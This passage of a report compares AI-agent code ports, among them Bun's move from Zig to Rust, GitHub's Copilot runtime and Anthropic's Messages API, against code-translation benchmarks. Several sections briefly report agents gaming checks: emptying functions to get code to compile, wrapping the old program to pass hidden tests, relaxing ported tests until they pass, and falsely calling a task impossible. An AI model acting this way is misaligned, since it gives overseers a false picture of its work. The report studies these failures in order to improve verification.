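By July 2026 the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most of them, according to Sumner, came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Three examples show how:

- Programmers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions always ran. In Rust, the kind of assertion that the agents chose disappears from the version that users receive, along with any code inside it. One assertion also updated a list of changed files. Without that update, some web projects failed to refresh properly during development. The developers' own test version still worked.
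- When Bun read a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte. The Rust version crashed.
- An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had used a larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The test suite had missed all 19 faults, and the count is a minimum. When Sumner published it, the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside Claude Code, which had used it since 17 June. Willison (2026), who writes about programming with AI, confirmed that Claude Code used it by searching the copy on one computer and finding the names of 563 Rust source files. The first stable release came later in the summer and brought the port to many more users.

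Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of security review with another Anthropic tool. It has also fed random inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, these random inputs had led to around 15 proposed fixes.

By Sumner's count, the new version also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. The clearest improvement was in memory use. In one benchmark, a single process combined the source files of the same project 2,000 times. The old version ended up using 6,745 MB and was still leaking about 3 MB with each repetition, while the new version levelled off at about 609 MB. Web servers and build tools ran 2% to 5% faster.

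About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which can contain operations that the compiler cannot check for memory errors. Most of these blocks are a single line that calls a C library or handles data from C++. Bun will continue to depend on such libraries, so Sumner expects the unsafe share to fall but not to reach zero.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, had followed Bun's development for years and thought poorly of its code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Kelley admits having doubted that the technology could manage such a port, but disputes much of Sumner's case for the port.

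Kelley's main objection is that Sumner relied on the test suite to catch faults in a million lines of new code, even though the same suite had missed the bugs that led to the port. This objection is partly right. A suite can be good at detecting changes between two versions even if it misses bugs that both versions have, and a port mainly needs to avoid changes. But the old bugs show that the suite left some behaviour untested, and a port can introduce new faults there, as this one did at least 19 times. The Rust compiler also checked the port for memory errors, a check that the Zig version lacked.

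Kelley calls the new code unreviewed. Agents reviewed all of it, and Sumner read many of the files side by side with the originals but does not describe any person reading the whole port.

Kelley also argues that the team could have had several of the benefits without changing languages. The figures support this for program size. On Linux, the program shrank from 88 MB to 70 MB, but only 6.8 MB of the reduction came from the initial rewrite. The rest came from later work, some of it unrelated to Rust. Sumner says even the first reduction came largely from ending Bun's overuse of a Zig feature, and Kelley says the Zig team had warned about that overuse for years. Sumner credits Rust with the speed increase because it lets the compiler optimise code across languages. Kelley replies that Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed.

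The case for Rust is stronger on memory. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but did not merge the change, because without automatic clean-up it was hard to be confident the fix was right. Kelley argues that teams get rid of such bugs by spending time on them, whatever the language. Nobody has tested how many of Bun's bugs the same effort would have removed from the Zig version.

Kelley also asked how long the new version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, at about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small change. Anthropic gives no exact figure for Bun but says compiling the Rust code takes minutes. Slow compilation affects agents as well as people, because both can make fewer attempts when each check takes longer. Sumner kept the compiler out of the translation stage for this reason, whereas a TypeScript port at Anthropic could run its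 compiler in every loop.

Sumner publicly answered one accusation, that the team had not really been testing the Zig version with random inputs, by linking to that work. The team had added the tool for this testing in November 2025, shortly before the acquisition, so Kelley may have been right about earlier years. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the rulebook, the trial run and the reviewers. That answers the charge of recklessness, but careful preparation could not show which faults the tests would miss.

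### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

GitHub took a slower approach to porting the Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. Agents ported it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the port, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (September 2026).

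GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece, whereas Sumner replaced all of Bun at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that a standard interface let the new Rust parts work alongside the remaining TypeScript, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub made the port in 128 pull requests, proposed changes that a team can review before accepting. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the program as a whole, ran against the new code at every stage, according to *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), so a failing test points to the most recent piece. In the Bun port, the agents had to write the whole program before they could run any test.

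Toub divided larger pieces among several agents. For the part that manages sessions, 15 agents worked on separate copies of the code. Toub kept their changes on separate branches, which prevented the kind of interference that had stopped Sumner's first run.

The model use cost about $120,000. GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the project, but colleagues built the connections to other programming languages, worked on the build system and reviewed changes. Toub himself says that a single developer "primarily" completed a project that would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

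The port's 800,000 lines were split across 128 pull requests, an average of more than 6,000 lines of new Rust each. Jovanović points out that no human read all of the code, so the tests and the reviewing agents had to catch any errors in the code that people didn't read.

In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside the program that uses it. In October, users still had to turn on the second mode. These gains are much larger than Bun's, as expected, since Bun was already written in a fast, low-level language before its port. The speed gains are weak evidence of how accurately the agents preserved the runtime's behaviour.

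### A port without an inherited test suite

Many programs don't have a test suite that works in a new language. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, faced this problem when porting an internal Python tool to TypeScript. He ported it because packaging the Python version took about eight minutes per platform, so every release meant a wait of around 30 minutes. Packaging now takes about two seconds.

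Anthropic describes how Krieger checked the port against the old program. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and Krieger treated every difference as a bug. A separate agent worked on each failing scenario, and the process repeated until all seven passed. The finished port had 165,000 lines, and Anthropic says it took a weekend.

Krieger was redesigning the program as well as translating it, so a file-by-file comparison like Sumner's trial would not have worked. Krieger instead had hundreds of agents port the entire program, then studied what went wrong, revised the rules and threw the code away. Krieger did the same after the second run and kept the code from the third.

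Seven scenarios cover little of a program this size, so Claude designed a larger set of tests. It ran them overnight for four nights in a row, fixing what failed, and found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed. But Claude wrote both the port and the tests, so if it misunderstood a feature, it might have made the same mistake in both, and the tests could miss it. Comparing the port directly with the old program avoids this problem, but covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to include.

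An older port done by hand gives an idea of what such a list has to cover. In 2017, Downie began moving DasBlog, blogging software with about 40,000 lines of code, to a new framework. Old web addresses still had to lead to the right pages, existing themes and news feeds had to keep working, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords. Downie thinks agents could have investigated several of these areas at once, but that the old behaviour would still have needed checking.

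Porting a live system poses a further problem, because users come to rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes checking the code as harder than writing it in such cases. Microsoft also moved a live system, the Copilot Cowork runtime, from Python to Rust, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026).

### The ports compared

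| | Bun | Copilot runtime | Krieger's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust | Python to TypeScript |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig; about 1 million lines added | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | 165,000 lines of TypeScript |
| Source of the check | Existing tests, independent of Bun's language | Existing end-to-end tests | Comparison with the old program in seven scenarios, then tests written by Claude |
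| Human role | One engineer prepared the rules, supervised the agents and read part of the code | One engineer led; colleagues worked on interfaces, builds and review | One developer revised the rules between three full runs |
| Time | 11 days to merge | About 14.5 weeks | A weekend, according to Anthropic; overnight tests on four nights |
| Model use | About $165,000 at list price | About $120,000 | 27 million tokens for the main part |
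| Known defects | 19 regressions by July 2026 | No count in Downie's account | No count in Anthropic's account |

The first two ports cost about the same per line of code produced, 16 cents for Bun and 15 cents for the Copilot runtime. Neither figure includes salaries, and the Bun figure leaves out the work after the merge.

The table can't show which port was most accurate. Only Bun has a number in the last row, because Sumner published one, and a count of faults also depends on how many people use the new program and how hard they look for them. The three checks differ greatly in strength, but the programs, languages and methods also differ, so the table can't show how much a stronger check helps either.

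### What case reports cannot show

None of these accounts describes a port that a team gave up on. The closest to failure were Krieger's first two runs, which readers know about only because the third succeeded. Agents have made a failed attempt less of a setback, and Anthropic presents this as an advantage because, in the worst case, a team deletes the code and tries again. But a deleted attempt also leaves little to write about. The Bun port could have been deleted too. When the compiler was still reporting more than 16,000 errors, Sumner wrote publicly that the code would very likely be thrown out.

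If 30% of large ports succeeded and teams were ten times as likely to publish a success as a failure, successes would make up 81% of the published reports. If teams never published failures, the figure would be 100%, whatever the true success rate. Published cases therefore show that agents can complete ports of this size, but not how often they do.

The companies also had a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells the model that ported Bun and Krieger's tool, and GitHub sells Copilot. Sumner did report the false starts and regressions, and outsiders can check some of the claims. Willison could confirm that Claude Code contained the Rust version, and Prisma, which runs a service on the new Bun, found that it handled failures that had caused trouble before. But it was Sumner who quoted Prisma's praise, and a company is less likely to quote a customer who had a bad experience.

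Outsiders could not easily repeat the Bun port at the time. Sumner used a version of the model that was not yet public, and US export controls later made the model unavailable for a period, as Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

Nobody did the same ports by hand, so the estimates of time saved have no comparison group. Sumner's figure of three engineers for a year and Toub's of a team for a year or two both come from people with long experience. The engineers who led these projects were also unusual. Sumner had created Bun and knew the code thoroughly, so other teams might need much longer to write the rules and recognise when the agents were going wrong.

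*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement's ambition for one engineer to port a million lines of code in a month. It warns that board members in government and finance will too readily believe that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines within months. Sumner has since added about a million lines in 11 days while porting Bun, so the pace alone is no longer implausible. But Bun had 60,000 tests that worked in either language, and Sumner had written the original. A government department with neither advantage would first have to build its own check, as Krieger did, but for a system many times larger.

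Some readers conclude that the Bun port was easy because the old program supplied the right answers. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, thinks this undersells the port, and argues that AI can build highly complex software wherever people can construct a way to verify it. The port is consistent with both views, since the agents had the old source code and a large test suite.

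## Controlled tests of code translation

Benchmarks of code translation give a less favourable picture than the production ports. In a benchmark, researchers choose the programs in advance and publish failures as well as successes, which case reports rarely do. Agents working alone usually reproduce some of a program's behaviour but seldom all of it, and their scores fall steeply on large programs.

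### How a translation benchmark works

The agent receives the source code of a working program, an empty folder, the name of the new language and the commands that will build and run the translation. The agent works until it stops on its own or runs out of time. The examiners then build and test the translation. Tests that check only the program's output, as Bun's did, work whatever language the program is written in.

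Unit tests call individual functions inside the program, so they have to be translated along with the code. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that test suites translated by agents from C++ to Rust often differed from the originals and were worse on about 55% of projects.

Scores also depend on whether the agent can see the tests. An agent that repairs its code until it passes a test can still get similar cases wrong. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Their system, Reboot, ported six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Every port passed all the tests that the agents had worked with, but passed between 62% and 92% of the tests that the agents never saw. The visible tests were fairly thorough, since they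 ran 74% to 88% of the lines in the original programs.

### RepoMod-Bench and the effect of size

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) hid all the tests from the agents. It has 21 real projects in eight languages, with 1.6 million lines of code and 11,616 tests that call each program from outside. The projects range from 14 to 211,000 lines. Agents had up to four hours per project and no human help. Codex CLI is OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode is an open-source agent that can use either company's models.

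| Agent | Model | Average share of tests passed | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 38.5 minutes |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 16.4 minutes |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% | 21.6 minutes |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 20.3 minutes |

Nearly all the ports compiled. The agents passed 91.3% of tests on average for projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for those between 10,000 and 50,000 lines, and 15.3% for larger ones. On uncrustify, a 162,000-line program that tidies source code, no agent passed a single test.

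Size is a poor guide to difficulty among the larger projects, although Li and colleagues call it the strongest predictor. The agents averaged 27% on jq, a 147,000-line tool for processing data, and 10% on taskwarrior, a 55,000-line task manager. Some large programs also require specialised knowledge. The mathematics program qalculate contains a symbolic algebra engine, but no agent wrote more than a basic calculator.

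On large projects, the agents often stopped with most of the work undone. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines to replace hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines. For taskwarrior, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of its more than 52 commands. The average times in the table are far below the four-hour limit, so the limit probably explains little of this.

A low score can also come from one small mistake. One port of tokei, which counts lines of code, was off by one in its counts and failed 96% of the tests. In a trial on an earlier set of ten projects, Claude Code returned to each of its ports for four more sessions. Its average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, mainly because it repaired a bad fault in its port of tokei, which went from 7.6% to 96.4%. Its port of taskwarrior rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%, because Claude Code did not add the missing commands.

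An agent can score well on hidden tests by submitting the old program in a new wrapper. In another trial, Codex CLI did this for five of the ten projects and scored 99.5%. The researchers then banned the practice in the instructions.

### Newer models on Vals AI's benchmark

The models in RepoMod-Bench date from late 2025. *Code Migration* (2026), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, reports results for much newer ones. Agents port 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, to the other four languages. Roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests check each of the 120 ports. Agents also port ten projects to Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The score is the average share of tests passed, with the 40 original programs weighted equally. A separate checker gives zero to any port that wraps the old program or contains stored answers.

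Version 1 closed in October 2026 with these leaders:

| Model | Score | Cost per port | Time per port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | $46.40 | 3 h 20 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | $57.82 | 2 h 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | $44.36 | 58 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.65% | $69.48 | 3 h 19 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |

The target language made little difference. Across all 79 models, the averages ranged from 21.9% for ports to Rust to 23.1% for ports to Java.

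In version 1.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.88%, Claude Opus 5.5 81.01% and GPT-6 Astra 80.58%, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. These scores were 13 to 17 points higher than the same models' scores in version 1. Vals AI had switched to a different agent program, Pi, and revised the test suites, but its announcement did not list the test changes. If the old suites contained faulty tests, version 1 understated what the models could do. The new agent program could also account for much of the gain, since the choice of agent program made a similar difference in RepoMod-Bench, where GPT-5.2 scored 12.6 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex CLI.

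### One agent or several

In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues tested whether dividing the work among agents helps. Their system has four agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first studies the old program and looks for equivalent libraries, the second writes a plan and outlines the new files, and the third translates the code and its tests. The fourth runs the tests, writes more for functions they miss, and reports failures to the translator, for up to five rounds.

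The researchers ran the system on 118 projects from earlier studies, averaging 1,975 lines each. The ports passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests, compared with 25.7% for the earlier tools. Much of that gap came from ports in which many tests could not run. On the projects where the researchers could check functions one at a time, the gap was smaller, with 97.8% passing compared with 66.9%. The agents had the original tests to work from, so the 86.5% is not comparable with a score on hidden tests.

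Some of the failures came from faulty tests. The port of one library, csv, failed 57 of the reference tests that an earlier team had translated from Java to Python, but passed all 57 when ReCodeAgent translated the tests itself. In the researchers' example, the reference test supplied one list where the Java test had supplied two separate pieces of text.

The summary of the study states that the pass rate fell by 40.4% on average, and presents this as a comparison between one agent and several. That figure matches the average of five different reductions, in percentage points:

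| Change to the system | Fall in test pass rate |
|---|---|
| No analysis agent | 22.7 points |
| No planning agent | 25.3 points |
| No validation agent | 30.3 points |
| One agent with a condensed prompt | 61.2 points |
| One agent with all the prompts joined together | 62.4 points |

Replacing the whole team with one agent lowered the pass rate by about 62 percentage points, to about 25%. The experiment doesn't show that several agents are always necessary, because the single-agent version also lacked the fixed sequence of stages and the repeated rounds of repair, and the researchers ran each version only once.

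### Kinds of translation bug

Ibrahimzada also worked on an earlier study of how translations go wrong. Ibrahimzada (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation*, a dissertation at the University of Illinois, describes how eight people spent about 630 hours sorting 1,748 failed translations by GPT-4. They arrived at 15 categories in five groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Differences between the languages | Breaking a rule of the new language; copying syntax that it lacks; choosing a library function that behaves differently; rewriting a library function incorrectly; misusing an operator |
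| Dependencies and logic | Missing library; missing definition; wrong loop or condition; added logic; omitted logic |
| Data | Wrong data type; misread input; wrongly formatted output |
| Limits of the model | One category |
| Other | One category |

One of the failures was a library function that behaves differently. The Java code took a single letter out of a piece of text, and the model replaced the call with a Go function that does something else:

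```
S.substring(i, i + 1)     // Java: the letter at position i
strings.IndexByte(S, c)   // Go, wrong: the position where c first occurs
S[i : i+1]                // Go, right for unaccented English text
```

Suppose *S* is "parse" and *i* is 1. Java returns "a", since it counts from zero. The wrong Go function returns a number, which the compiler rejects if the rest of the program expects text. The last line also returns "a", but Go indexes strings by byte, and "é" takes up two bytes. With "café" and *i* = 3, Java returns "é" and Go returns half of it. This code still compiles, and it passes any test that uses only unaccented letters.

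GPT-4, released in 2023, had to translate each program without running anything. Across the seven models in that study, 77.8% of failed translations did not compile. The agents in RepoMod-Bench could run the compiler, and at least 95% of their ports compiled. Differences between libraries still caused errors. For example, Go and Rust support slightly different search patterns, and the two agents using GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of the tests for gitleaks, a program that searches code for passwords, while the two using Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%.

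### Passing most tests and passing all of them

A model can have a high average score and still complete very few ports. On the command-line part of the first version of Vals AI's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 ports. But Claude Fable 5, which ranked tenth overall, was the only model compared that passed every test on any port, and it did so on six. The comparison also included Claude Opus 5.5, but apparently not Sonnet 5.5.

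Part of this follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a program has 1,000 behaviours and a port gets each one right with a probability of 99.9%. The port will pass about 99.9% of the tests, but its chance of getting every behaviour right is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. With 2,000 behaviours the chance is 14%. Real faults are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Scattered mistakes would leave the expected share of tests passed at 99.9% however large the program is, so the fall to 15.3% in RepoMod-Bench must have another cause, such as missing features or faults that break many tests at once.

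In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 large migrations, some to a new language and others to a new framework, platform or build system. The agent actually replaced the old technology in 340 of 520 attempts. Of those 340, 58% passed at least 99% of the hidden checks, but only 26% passed them all. Migrations to a new language were hardest, with 12 complete passes in 182 attempts.

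Eighteen attempts failed exactly one check. For example, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks on the same web application, but their versions changed the ending of the home page's address from "/#/" to "/". Hong and colleagues point out that this change breaks existing bookmarks and shared links, so even one failed check can matter to users.

### Why production ports did better

The production teams reported that their ports passed every test, but the agents could run those tests throughout, so the closest comparison is Reboot's 100% on visible tests. On the first full run of Bun's test suite, about 23% of the test files failed. The port would have scored about 77% at that point, in the same range as the leading models on Vals AI's benchmark. The agents worked on the failures for another three and a half days.

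| | Bun | Reboot | ReCodeAgent | RepoMod-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of old program | 535,000 lines | 6,000 to 23,000 lines | 1,975 lines on average | 14 to 211,000 lines |
| Tests available to the agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human help | One engineer supervising | 1 to 11 interventions | None | None |
| Time | 11 days | 28 to 90 hours | 57 minutes on average | 16 to 39 minutes on average |
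| Model cost | About $165,000 | $460 to $1,780 | $15.30 on average | Not reported |
| Result | All visible tests; 19 regressions found by July | All visible tests; 62% to 92% of unseen tests | 86.5% of tests | 30% to 48% of hidden tests |

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of the old program, about 40 times as much as ReCodeAgent's ports. A higher cost doesn't guarantee a better port, though. In the first version of Vals AI's test, Claude Fable 5 cost $112 per port and scored 55%, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $6.51 and scored 65%. A large budget probably helps most when agents can see from failing tests what remains to be done. An agent in RepoMod-Bench that had written 12 of taskwarrior's 52 commands saw no such failures unless it compared its port with the old program.

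Human help may matter more than the little time it takes would suggest. Reboot's users spent about five minutes on each intervention, so less than an hour on any port. They gave guidance, for instance when an agent wrongly reported that a task was impossible, but did not fix code. Sumner's changes to the instructions during the Bun port similarly stopped agents from replacing functions with empty ones.

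The choice of projects also favours the production ports, because their teams picked programs they knew well and could test. Benchmarks are biased in the other direction, because they use well-known open-source projects that the models have probably seen in training. Some of these projects already have a port in the new language, as jq does in Go, but the agents still failed most of the jq tests.

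## Ports that pass their tests and still behave differently

Every score in those benchmarks depends on tests written in advance, but users of a live service also do things that no test covers. Anthropic measured how much this matters when it ported its Messages API from Python to Rust. Customers' programs use this API to send text to Claude and receive its replies. When the new version passed about 98% of its tests, it gave the model exactly the same text as the old version for only about a quarter of the real requests compared.

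### A week to write, months to check

When Anthropic built the API in 2023, the API did little more than pass requests to the model. By late 2025 it also had to check each request, convert it into a form the model can read, split it into tokens and run it through safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful content. It then sorted each reply into text, reasoning and requests to use tools. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Python added overhead at each of these steps.

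The engineers tried a smaller change first, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026). They rewrote only the part that interprets the model's output and called it from the Python code. This cut processor use by 8% to 10%. But data had to cross between the two languages three times for every token, and the company decided the saving did not justify the extra complexity.

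In 2024, one engineer proposed a full rewrite of Anthropic's API and another flatly refused. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, so writing the code was no longer the obstacle. Claude produced a first version of the API's core in about a week. Getting that version ready for customers took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

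### What the two figures measure

The old API had about 700 integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98% of them and failed roughly 14. The one-quarter figure comes from a different comparison, in which both versions received the same real requests and a program compared the text each prepared for the model.

Emoji caused some of the mismatches. The Python version replaced emoji and certain other characters with their character codes, while the Rust version left them as they were. Python's standard library can write 👍 as `\ud83d\udc4d`. Software that decodes this notation gets the same emoji, but a language model reads the undecoded text, so it receives twelve characters from one version and a single emoji from the other. Claude accepts almost any text, so the difference produces no error message, but it may change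 the reply.

Each test counts equally in a suite's pass rate, however many customers use the feature it covers. A few common faults can therefore affect most live requests but barely change the pass rate. If four unrelated faults each affected 30% of requests, only 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, of requests would avoid all four. A suite of 700 tests could easily include only a few tests for those faults, or none.

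The comparison also required identical text, while a test usually checks only some conditions on the result. Many of the mismatches may have been as small as an emoji, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of customers would have received a worse reply. The effect of the mismatches is hard to judge because Claude's replies vary even when the input stays the same.

Writing more tests would have helped only up to a point. Twenty features that can each be on or off give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one second each, testing them all would take 12 days for a single model, and with 30 features it would take 34 years. Even if each of the 700 tests used a different combination of the 20 features, they would cover less than 0.07% of the total. Live traffic is only a sample too, but it contains the combinations that customers use.

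### Tests that became easier to pass

The 700 tests were tied to the Python code, so they had to change along with it. 日本時事新聞 reports that an audit of the ported tests found more than 100 places where they checked less than the originals had.

Suppose an original test checks that the API reports 12 tokens for a message, but the ported test checks only that it reports a number. The Rust version could then miscount every message and still pass. A weakened test raises the false-accept rate without lowering the pass rate, so people watching the pass rate get no warning.

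A test can be weakened by mistake when it is ported. For example, whoever ports it may drop a condition that refers to an internal part of the old program and forget to replace it. An agent can also game a test by relaxing it until it passes, much as some of the agents that ported Bun emptied functions to make the code compile.

Anthropic advises running the ported tests on a deliberately broken copy of the program, which can reveal some weakened tests. In the example, a copy that miscounts tokens would expose the weakened test. But somebody has to think of breaking the token count, so the method finds only the weaknesses its users anticipate.

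### How repairs inflate a test score

A pass rate can overstate a port's accuracy even if nobody weakens a test, because the agent repairs the faults that the tests reveal and leaves the others. Suppose a program has 10,000 behaviours, the test suite covers 2,000 of them, and the first draft of the port gets 95% right in both groups. The first test run then gives a fair estimate of the whole program. It reveals 100 faults, and another 400 remain where no test looks. The next results depend on how the agent repairs the 100:

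| Stage | Tested behaviours right | Untested behaviours right | All behaviours right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After repairs that fix only the tested cases | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| After repairs that also fix half of the other faults | 100% | 97.5% | 98% |

A narrow repair might add a special rule for the exact input in the test, while a broader one corrects the underlying misunderstanding and so also fixes similar cases that no test covers. The test score is 100% after either repair, but the difference on untested cases can be large. The interpreters that Wang and colleagues ported did worse on unseen tests than on visible ones.

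An agent therefore needs one set of examples to work with and another to judge the result. Live traffic can supply the second set, because new requests keep arriving.

### One model reply for two versions

Anthropic compared its two versions by a method that engineers call shadowing. The old version keeps serving customers while the new one processes copies of their requests:

1. A request goes to both versions, and each prepares the text for the model.
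2. A program compares the two texts.
3. The model runs once.
4. Its reply goes through both versions, and the program compares the results.

If each version had called the model separately, the second call could have counted towards the customer's bill and usage limits. The replies could also have differed even if both versions worked correctly, because Claude can answer the same input differently each time. Replaying a single reply to both versions removes that variation, so any remaining difference comes from the software around the model.

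For each mismatch, the engineers recorded the stage at which it occurred, its position in the text and the length of the difference, without reading the requests or replies. A fault tends to produce the same pattern each time. In the emoji example, the Python text is eight bytes longer than the Rust text where the 👍 occurs. Every 10 to 30 minutes, a program grouped the mismatches by pattern and alerted a coordinating Claude agent if it found a new pattern. The coordinator assigned another agent to each pattern and opened a Slack thread where engineers could follow the work.

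The assigned agent guessed at the cause, wrote a request that reproduced the mismatch, and changed the Rust code until both versions gave the same result. Comparing the prepared texts took less than a second because it didn't involve the model, so the agent could try many changes. If an engineer approved the fix, the team included it in the comparison with live traffic to see whether the pattern had disappeared. This second check matters because the agent wrote the first one itself, and a fix that worked only for the agent's own request would pass the first check but leave the pattern in live traffic.

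### A matching fix that an engineer rejected

Code can produce the right output and still not belong in the program. In mid-May, one of the largest remaining mismatches arose because the Rust version's instructions to the model left out the description of the web search tool. An agent proposed copying the description into a file for the Rust version to read. This made the two versions match, but an engineer rejected the fix, 日本時事新聞 recounts. Before release, the Rust version would have to fetch the description from the internal service that holds it, so the team would have had to discard the shortcut.

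The file would also have gone out of date as soon as somebody changed the description at its source. A comparison made in May could not show that. More live traffic might have exposed the problem, but only after such a change, whereas an engineer who knew how the service worked could see it straight away.

The team wrote down why it rejected fixes and what the right approach was, for later agents to read. In June, Claude condensed about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule required agents to reproduce what the Python code did, without guessing. Claude then searched the existing Rust code and found seven more places that relied on guesses.

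Anthropic moved general traffic to the Rust version in September. Each request now uses about 70% less processor time, and for Claude Code customers the median wait for the first part of a reply fell by about 20%. The service kept running throughout, and the company kept developing new features.

### Google's GIF decoder

Two versions of a program are easier to compare when the program only turns one file into one result. Google had such a case in giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the port of giflib to Rust as a way to reduce memory errors. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) attribute up to 70% of serious security flaws to such errors.

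The engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils gave the C code to Google's model Gemini and asked it to translate the code into Rust. They kept the names that other programs use to call the library, so the Rust version could replace the original. The first draft needed human corrections, mainly where Rust and C code exchange data and must agree on which side is responsible for a piece of memory. Gemini then made repeated repairs while the engineers compared the two versions. 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that they decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and required the resulting images to match bit for bit.

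If the finished port matched the original on 30 million randomly chosen files that were not used to repair it, the true mismatch rate on files of that kind would very probably be below one in ten million. That would be a strong result for ordinary images. It would be only weak evidence about files that an attacker has built to break the decoder, because such files are rare in any collection of real images.

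Google therefore also used fuzzing, in which a program automatically generates large numbers of unusual inputs. Combined with differential testing, fuzzing can find inputs on which two versions produce different results, even if neither crashes. Google's run made 200 million attempts in six days and found two faults in the old C code. The decompression code handled one unusual case badly, and an earlier patch had introduced a bug that let the library write outside its allocated memory.

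These faults are exceptions to the rule that the old program defines correct behaviour, because a port should not keep a security hole. Differential testing shows that two versions differ, but an engineer has to decide which one to change.

Outside researchers later reported the memory fault too. NVD's *CVE-2026-26740*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes a buffer overflow that lets a remote attacker cause a denial of service (make a program or service unavailable). The flaw did not affect Google's production systems, which already ran the Rust version. Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced the longest delays. That step relies on Rust's memory guarantees, since the 30 million matching images would not have justified it by themselves. The guarantees also cover inputs that nobody has tried,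 provided that any code marked "unsafe" is sound.

The project is still far from an automatic method. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) stresses that human oversight is still needed, and giflib is less than a hundredth the size of Bun.

### Libraries written from a specification

A program written from a specification has no earlier version to compare it with. In *Zero-copy protobuf and ConnectRPC for Rust*, McGinniss describes two Rust libraries from Anthropic that were written this way. Buffa reads and writes Protocol Buffers, a format for exchanging structured data, and connect-rust lets programs call each other over a network. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work in six weeks under McGinniss's direction.

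Both libraries passed their full conformance suites, which are tests meant to show that a program follows a published standard. For connect-rust this meant about 12,800 tests. McGinniss, who had every reason to present the result as a success, calls passing them "necessary but far from sufficient" for production, and did not consider the libraries ready until weeks later. A security review found four faults that the tests had missed:

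- The server limited the size of incoming messages, but the client accepted whatever a server sent, however large.
- The default method for unpacking compressed data checked the size only after unpacking everything. A small malicious file could therefore expand until it filled the computer's memory. The built-in compression formats avoided the problem, but any format that a user added could inherit it.
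- The server set no time limit for starting an encrypted connection, so a client could connect, send nothing and hold the connection open for ever.
- A request could ask for a time limit of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 seconds, about 585 billion years. Adding this to the current time crashed the code. A comment in the code noted that the standard allows only eight digits, but the code did not enforce the limit.

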